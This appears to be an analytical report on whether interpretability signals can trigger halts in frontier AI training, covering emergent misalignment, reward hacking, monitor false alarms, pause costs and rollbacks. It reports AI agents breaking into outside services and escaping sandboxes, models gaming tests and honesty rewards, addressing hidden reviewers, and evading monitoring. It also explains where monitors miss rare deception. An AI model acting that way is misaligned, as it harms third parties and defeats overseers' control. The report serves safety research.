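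A weaker pull would reduce this effect but worsen another problem. The definition applies only where no nearby weights have a lower loss, and in the middle of training some do. The chain may move toward them, continuing the training, and the estimate can then even be negative. Hoogland and colleagues report that a strong enough pull gave them stable estimates throughout training, and that the estimator had also worked away from minima in earlier research. They say that why it works there is an open problem. Lau and colleagues warn that too strong a pull makes the sampler insensitive to the shape of the loss surface.

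A rise in the coefficient also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned something more sophisticated. Partly in answer to criticism from Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues describe a model with a single weight that blends a simple rule with a random lookup table. The simple rule has the higher coefficient, 1/2 compared with 1/16 for the table, because of how the weight enters the formula. They agree that the coefficient measures complexity for one particular model, though they think it may be less arbitrary for real neural networks.

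### Rare behaviour and late boundaries

Averaging can hide rare behaviour here just as it does in a dictionary's reconstruction error, and for deception this is probably a more serious obstacle than the sampler. Suppose part of the model matters on only one token in a million, and breaking it would raise the loss on those tokens by at most 10 nats, which is a great deal. With $n\beta\approx 22$, these tokens can add no more than

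$$22\times10^{-6}\times10\approx0.0002$$

to the estimate. In their smaller experiment, Hoogland and colleagues found that repeating an estimate with different random numbers changed it by about 4. A model could therefore learn to deceive in rare situations without any visible change in the coefficient. If the analyst estimated it on honeypot transcripts in which 1% of tokens used that part of the model, the limit would rise to about 2, which is still within the noise.

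The published stages also come from complete curves. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place a boundary where the slope is close to zero. They acknowledge that the result depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the slope tolerance, but the procedure needs no further judgement once these are fixed.

During the run, however, an analyst cannot tell a brief plateau from the end of the curve. Waiting for one more checkpoint would add a check interval to the delay. An alarm that compares each new estimate with the previous ones would be faster but more vulnerable to noise, and Hoogland and colleagues don't test one.

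### Using the signal to schedule deeper checks

Because so many changes are harmless, a change in the coefficient is a better reason to examine the model than to stop the run. Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint and running compute-intensive tools only when it changes would currently save little computation. An estimate with batches of 500,000 tokens takes ten hours longer than harvesting activations and fitting a new dictionary of a million features on the same GPUs.

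The plan could save reviewers' time instead. If they need 33 hours to read the transcripts from one scan, as in the earlier example, reading them at three checkpoints rather than twelve saves about 300 hours. But they would be skipping checkpoints based on a measure that can't detect rare deception. Keeping the regular checks and adding more when the coefficient changes would be safer. If results take one day, going from five-day to one-day intervals would shorten the longest delay from 6 days to 2. The shorter intervals could start only after the estimate that prompts them is ready, which also takes a day.

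A developer could also use a small model to decide when to run the checks. Measuring a model with 3 million weights throughout its training costs very little compared with a frontier run. Hoogland and colleagues found that a one-layer version began to use token positions and common sequences at step 900, the same point as the two-layer one. A small model might show when to expect early, simple changes in a larger model trained on the same data. It can't show when to expect abilities that it never acquires itself, presumably including strategic deception.

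## Whether internal signs appear before bad behaviour: emergent misalignment

A halt trigger based on a model's internals is most useful if the internal sign appears before the bad behaviour. Researchers can test whether it does by studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly in general. This is hard to test on deception, because researchers can't wait for deception to arise on its own.

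Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can produce this change at will, so they can save checkpoints during fine-tuning and see whether an internal measure or the behaviour changes first.

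Call the time between the two the lead, $L$. A non-blocking check is certain to produce a decision before the misbehaviour only if $L$ is at least $I+T$, the longest delay to a halt. With a shorter lead, the outcome depends on when the next checkpoint falls. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any point between two checkpoints, and the analysts recognise it at once, the chance of deciding in time is

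$$\frac{L-T}{I}\qquad\text{for } T\le L\le I+T$$

If checkpoints are checked every five days and results take one day, an internal sign that appears three days before the bad behaviour has a 40% chance of being reported before the behaviour starts, and one that appears less than a day before has no chance.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fitted a dictionary of 2.1 million features to the middle layer, using pre-training text. They then ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. To see which ones made the original model misbehave, they added the direction of each of these features to its activations.

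Ten features had a strong effect. Wang and colleagues call the strongest the "toxic persona", and it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they make bad advice more likely.

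To test how early the toxic persona feature responds, researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code, and the misalignment score was zero at lower shares.

That is a large gap in the share of bad data, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure when either change happened within a run. Suppose the share of bad health advice in a developer's data grew from zero by one percentage point a day, and each day's model resembled one trained on that day's mixture. The feature would rise on day 5 and the misbehaviour would start on day 25, a comfortable lead of 20 days. But if the share stayed at 10%, the feature would rise and the misbehaviour might never start.

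The gap also depends on how sensitive the behavioural test is. Finding no misaligned answers in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so a larger test might have found the problem at a lower share. The choice of questions also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards, but only 6% of the time on the 48 they had chosen in advance.

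### A direct test of the lead

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, the persona vector. It is the difference between a model's average activations when the model shows a trait, such as evil, and when it doesn't. An analyst can track how far a model moves along this direction during fine-tuning without fitting a dictionary.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested the idea with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They derived each direction from the model before fine-tuning by giving it system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average activations under the two kinds of prompt, and $\bar h_k$ is the average at checkpoint $k$ on 115 neutral prompts, the direction and the movement along it are

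$$d=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert},\qquad \Delta s_k=(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d$$

They then fitted a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They checked each run every 10 steps, which gave 468 test checkpoints. At 217 of these, more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of those 217 (1.8%) and raised false alarms at five of the other 251 (2.0%). An "evil" persona vector on its own missed 3.7% of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms at 25.5% of the others. A dictionary missed at least 32% of the misaligned checkpoints, though it had only 256 features.

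The monitor was accurate but gave almost no warning. In the 24 runs where misbehaviour emerged, the alarm came before it in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests. For emergent misalignment, those tests also take fairly little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein's test has 240 prompts with three answers each.

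The monitor often needs recalibrating in a new setting. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, the monitor missed more than 21% of the bad checkpoints. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed all of them before refitting and 16% afterward. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start.

### Abrupt transitions and a failed replication

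*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two studies that instead looked for a sudden change in the weights. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that small adapters learn the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changes well after a peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the weight corrections. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch also found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona.

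The gradient norm would be a convenient alarm because the training program already computes the gradient. But like other general detectors of change, it doesn't show what the model is learning.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To detect sharp turns in the adapter's weights $v_t$, they used Turner and colleagues' measure

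$$\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

which is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed course. Because the measure uses the weights from five steps later, it is always at least five steps late.

The measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not correlate with the rate of misaligned answers and did not recur in the later phases. The measure rose and fell throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient norm also had no clear peak before the misbehaviour. These results come from one model, trained mainly on one dataset, so they don't refute the earlier findings, but a developer would need a sign that works in more than one laboratory's set-up.

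Other findings have held up better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for deception, sarcasm and similar personas in four open models after fine-tuning on bad data. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. This confirms that such features can cause misaligned behaviour, but the study compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the features appear before the behaviour does.

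The timing of the behaviour itself varies a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. Where misalignment appeared, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. How far internal signs precede bad behaviour in small models may therefore be a poor guide to frontier models.

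### A longer lead in reinforcement learning

The most encouraging result comes from a study of reward hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with flawed tests. One flaw let the model pass by submitting an object that evaluates as equal to any correct answer. They date the start of sustained hacking to step 164, when at least a quarter of the model's solutions passed the flawed tests but failed nearly all of the proper ones.

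At step 22, the model's activations began to represent whether a solution was correct. At step 43 they began to represent whether the tests would accept it, and at step 96 how to exploit the tests, which was 68 steps before sustained hacking. Only the last is much reason for alarm, since a good programmer also has the first two abilities.

However, an analyst could not have seen this sign at step 96, because Beigi and colleagues derived the directions from the checkpoint at step 200. The model was also using the fake-equality trick on at least one problem by step 40, so the sign at step 96 comes too late for a developer who wants to stop the first hack.

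A behavioural measure on the same run needed no later checkpoint. The researchers showed each checkpoint known hacks and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. By step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began, the model answered all three questions correctly for 35% of the hacks. The researchers chose the 35% level afterwards, but the score helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

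When the researchers switched to proper tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score barely changed. Sustained hacking returned 22 steps after they brought back the flawed tests.

### Comparing the leads with a check's delay

The runs differ in length, so the last column below stretches each of them to 60 days.

| Work | Internal sign or warning | Misbehaviour | Lead | In a 60-day run |
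|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, persona feature | 5% bad data | 25% or 75% bad data | 20 or 70 percentage points | not measured in time |
| Nghiem and colleagues, seven traits | same checkpoint in 16 of 24 runs | more than 6% of answers | 0.4 of about 120 steps | 5 hours |
| Rao and colleagues, turn in the weights | spike at step 200 | no correlation with the spike | none | none |
| Beigi and colleagues, activations | step 96 | step 164 | 68 of 200 steps | 20 days |
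| Beigi and colleagues, direct questions | step 124 | step 164 | 40 of 200 steps | 12 days |

With $I+T$ at 6 days, both leads from Beigi and colleagues would be long enough. A 5-hour lead would be too short with a one-day turnaround. Even with a one-hour turnaround, it would allow a timely decision in only about 3% of cases, unless the developer also checked every few hours.

The conversion to days is a guess, because nobody knows whether a lead grows with the length of the run. If the lead stays at 68 steps, it would last 19 minutes at the pace of the earlier pre-training example, which took 25,800 steps in five days. Reinforcement learning steps are much slower because the model must write out its attempts, but the lead could still be shorter than six days.

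Developers would not need to detect internal signs before bad behaviour appears if they could predict misalignment from the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of misalignment from the dataset and the original model before fine-tuning starts. This method would be harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model writes much of its own training text during training.

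### Signs chosen afterwards, and misbehaviour in the open

Wang and colleagues were able to select the toxic persona feature because they already had misaligned models to compare. They tried to reduce this advantage by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. An analyst could read the labels of 100 features in an afternoon, but the experiment doesn't show that the analyst would have known which four mattered.

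A developer could prepare by deliberately misaligning a copy of the model, then checking the real run for the features that appear in the copy. There is some evidence that this would work, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned model. But the preparation needs relevant examples. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful advice from the calibration data, along with the only other dataset that had misaligned all four models, the share of missed cases rose to 68%.

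Wang and colleagues also say their case was fairly easy. The misbehaviour was known and easy to elicit, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the features behind the misbehaviour were likely to stand out. Months of varied post-training would change many features at once.

Above all, these models misbehave openly. Some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona. A model that conceals its aims need not activate a feature for cartoonish villains. The closest example to hidden misbehaviour is a model that OpenAI trained to cheat on coding problems. The main misalignment test missed the problem, giving the model a score of 0%, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other behavioural tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

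### False alarms over twenty checks

Even an accurate monitor will raise false alarms if the developer uses it often enough. If each check of a healthy model has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

If a healthy run is checked 20 times and false alarms are independent, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which has a 2.0% false-alarm rate, has a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Their persona vector, which has a 25.5% rate, has a 99.7% chance. A rule that stopped training at every alarm would therefore interrupt many healthy runs.

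To reduce the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5%, the developer can allow only a 0.26% chance per check, and a stricter threshold misses more real cases. The table assumes that healthy and misaligned checkpoints have normally distributed scores with a separation $d'$ of 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. The confirming test in the last row is a separate analysis that passes 90% of real cases and 10% of false alarms.

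| Rule | False alarms per check | Healthy runs with a false alarm in 20 checks | Real cases missed per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 5% | 64% | 9% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.5% | 10% | 34% |
| Strictest threshold | 0.26% | 5% | 42% |
| Loose threshold and confirming test | 0.5% | 10% | 18% |

For the same number of false alarms, the confirming test is clearly better than the stricter threshold, but if it takes a day, $I+T$ rises from 6 days to 7. A developer who doesn't want to train a suspect model during that day could pause training only after an alarm. At the loose threshold a healthy run has one false alarm on average, so these pauses would delay it by about a day in total.

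Checks on checkpoints from one run are correlated, because each checkpoint develops from the one before and analysts often use the same prompts and monitor. Suppose the checks fall into five groups of four, and all the checks in a group give the same result. The chance of at least one false alarm then falls from 64% for independent checks to $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. If all 20 always agree, the chance is 5%. The average number of false alarms remains one per run in every case, so correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

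Correlation between checks also makes repeating them less useful. If the developer waits for two alarms in a row, about 4% of healthy runs trigger a false alarm when checks are independent, but the figure stays at 23% when checks are correlated in groups of four. Waiting for the second alarm also adds a full check interval to the delay. Misses are correlated too, so a monitor that misses a problem at one checkpoint may well miss it at the next.

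In Nghiem and colleagues' data, all five false alarms came in runs that later turned bad, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed safe. If the alarms had fallen at random among the safe checkpoints, the chance of this would have been under 1%, so some of them were probably early warnings. But 12 runs are too few to establish how often the monitor would interrupt a healthy run. Even with no false alarms in 12, the true share of healthy runs interrupted could be as high as 22%.

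## What it costs to hold a frontier run: the pauses of 2026

The harm from a false alarm depends on the cost of stopping a run. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed frontier training in 2026, for periods of 11 days to at least six weeks. Their stated reasons were models' behavior, models' possible capabilities, and weak security, and neither company cited an interpretability finding.

### The pauses from July to November

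Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research cluster run, including RL runs, that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

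On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Besides the break-in, it cited early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

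OpenAI spent these weeks isolating its training systems, extending its monitoring and raising its standards for alignment. The length of the pause therefore depended mainly on how long these repairs took. A developer whose halt trigger fired would probably face a similar delay, in addition to the check's turnaround time.

The second pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days. Three weeks later, OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed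 the flaws they had used.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower, covering higher-risk RL environments (the tasks and simulated systems in which a model trains) for unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and came after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a better classifier.

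In November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Because the delay came before the run started, there was no checkpoint of the new model to examine.

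### What part internal evidence played

Activation classifiers may have helped OpenAI notice the September breach, because they are the first stage of its live monitoring. But the company paused training because the model had reached the internet, which would have been a reason to stop whatever its activations looked like.

Two other decisions in 2026 were based on model behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

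Anthropic used interpretability after the incidents to help explain them. The company wanted to know whether its models had realised they were on the real internet, and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. Researchers reran the models with small changes to the environment and examined their internal state.

Transcripts alone may not settle such questions. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses a case in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The office complains that Anthropic had not adequately answered an earlier question about evidence other than transcripts. A feature for fake content, like the one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, might show whether the model still represented the environment as artificial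 when it acted, but establishing that this was why it acted would take more work.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its audits of recent models had combined behavioural tests with interpretability, so the miss is some evidence against both methods.

### The price of an idle cluster

Stopping and restarting a run is technically routine. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. The length of a hold therefore matters more than the work of stopping and restarting.

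OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a GPU costs 2 dollars an hour, which is an assumption, a cluster of that size costs

$$100{,}000\times24\times\$2=\$4.8\text{ million}$$

a day. A run that needs 60 days of training then costs $288 million in hardware time, before any holds.

An idle cluster can do other work. Suppose this work is worth a share $u$ of the cluster's price, and that changing over to it and back takes $s$ hours in total, during which the hardware produces nothing useful. At a cost of $C$ per hour, a hold of $T$ hours costs

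$$C\left[s+(1-u)(T-s)\right]$$

The last column of the table uses $u=0.7$ and $s=2$ hours. All rows assume 12 blocking checks, one every five days, with the last on the final checkpoint.

| Hold at each check | Share of calendar time | Delay to the run | Cost if the cluster is idle | Cost if it does other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4.8% | 3 days | $14 million | $8 million |
| 24 hours | 16.7% | 12 days | $58 million | $21 million |
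| Two weeks | 73.7% | 168 days | $806 million | $245 million |

If the cluster stayed idle, holding the run for two weeks at every check would cost almost three times as much as the training. A single two-week hold would cost $67 million with the cluster idle, or about $20 million if it ran other work. Running other work helps least during the six-hour hold, because the changeover takes up a third of that time.

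How much other work can continue during a hold depends on the reason for it. In August, OpenAI could continue with smaller runs. The September pause also covered evaluations and internal use of its strongest models, which left fewer jobs to run, although the red-teaming used a lot of compute. At the assumed price, 11 idle days would cost $53 million. OpenAI has not published the cost of either pause, but it says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

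Continuous monitoring also costs money. If inference makes up 60% of an RL run's computation, OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20% on that inference adds 12% to the run's computation, or $35 million over 60 days on the example cluster. This is between the costs of the six-hour and 24-hour holds with idle hardware.

Running other jobs on the hardware during a pause reduces the bill, but the model still arrives late. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daylong holds would add 12 days to a run, which is also a serious delay by that measure because it is more than a quarter of Anthropic's.

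A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for making all developers hold their runs under the same conditions. OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause when it called for common standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Its head of global affairs had already asked for shared rules on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). If every developer lost 12 days per run, none would fall behind the others, but all their models would come out later.

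### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The main argument for non-blocking checks is that a developer can undo training. If an analysis reveals a problem in last week's checkpoint, the developer can discard everything since the last good checkpoint and resume training from there.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both behaviours were visible in its text. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments to keep the model from learning it again. Without such changes, a rollback would probably only postpone the problem. On the example cluster, three days of training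 would cost $14 million.

OpenAI plans something similar with GPT-6.1 Astra. It hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs, which would preserve the pre-training.

If a developer can roll back to the last good checkpoint, non-blocking checks look very good in theory. Suppose checks are $I$ days apart and each takes $T$ days. A check that finds nothing delays the run by $T$ days if it is blocking and not at all if it isn't. When a check finds a problem that arose since the last good checkpoint, the developer loses $I+T$ days either way, though with a blocking check $T$ of those days were spent waiting rather than training. Blocking therefore never saves calendar time.

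Blocking can still save hardware time, because a waiting cluster can do other work, while discarded training is worth nothing. If a share $q$ of checks leads to a rollback, and the changeover takes no time, not blocking is cheaper whenever

$$q<1-u$$

With $u=0.7$, this holds if fewer than 30% of checks end in a rollback. If 30% or more did, the developer would have bigger problems than the cost of checking.

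False alarms add to the cost under either arrangement. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a healthy run would average 0.6 false alarms in 12 checks. If the developer rolled back six days each time, it would lose an average of 3.6 days, or $17 million. Confirming an alarm before discarding anything would avoid most of that loss.

A rollback also requires a good checkpoint from before the problem and some idea of when it began. The developer has to store the optimizer's running averages of past gradients as well as the weights. For a trillion weights, a full checkpoint might take 14 terabytes, and 12 would take 168 terabytes. A crosscoder could help identify when the problem began.

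People can also lengthen the rollback. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. By April its automated monitors were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. The company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that were broken or open to cheating.

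### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

The rollback argument depends on the harm being in the weights. If a model has broken into another company's systems, deleting its latest weights does not retrieve stolen data or remove a program it left behind. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

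Many of the known breaches happened during evaluations, but the September incident shows that a model can also reach the internet during training. Developers don't always notice in time to limit the damage. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of old transcripts.

Analyzing checkpoints while training continues suits harms that build up in the weights, such as a growing tendency to cheat or conceal. Anthropic showed how far such a tendency can go by training a model on 80 real RL environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, and it behaved much worse than the original model. A developer who noticed such a change a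 few days late could discard the changed weights, if the model had done nothing outside its sandbox in the meantime.

Developers need containment and live monitoring to stop a break-in that takes minutes, because a check that takes hours would finish too late. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. This also makes non-blocking checks safer, because a model that changes for the worse has fewer ways to do harm. These safeguards can fail, though. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified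 this.

Blocking checks are most useful just before a model gains more access, for example to new tools, company systems or the internet. Anthropic's 24-hour window before internal use is one such check. Holding a run for 24 hours at only three such points would add three days and cost $14 million in idle hardware, compared with 12 days and $58 million for holding it at every checkpoint.

A hold can also be worthwhile when the model's abilities are dangerous. Someone who steals a highly capable checkpoint keeps it, whatever the developer does to the original. The developer therefore needs to have security in place before training produces the weights, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next run.

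### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In its 28 September statement, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the initial guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply to RL but not to internal or external deployment.

During alignment training, developers should review their training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in tasks, and penalise them for attempting it. They should keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide it. Anthropic discovered this year that it had accidentally trained on such reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds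 for this.

For containment, developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, subject to a safety analysis, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. Monitoring should run live and catch a high share of misaligned actions. A serious alert should page the person on call and automatically pause the run.

None of the measures in the newspaper's summary specifically calls for evidence from inside the model, but developers could use such evidence for at least two of them. OpenAI already uses it in live monitoring. When a model recognises a test but its output doesn't show it, developers may be able to detect this only in the model's activations. A blocking threshold for test recognition comes close to a halt trigger. Anthropic's experience suggests that a sensible threshold would be hard to set, because its different ways of measuring test recognition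 gave conflicting results.

OpenAI has since put part of the plan into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. If the central system that authorises these jobs fails, it refuses all requests for model output. OpenAI says that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of alignment slow its releases.

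Researchers may soon read the internals of OpenAI's models during training as well. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs to find faults and study alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of its work.

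Apollo Research, another of the evaluators, will examine training checkpoints and other evidence to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Its assessment will include the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work on this for four months. That is enough time for a thorough study but much too slow for a check that has to stop a run in progress.
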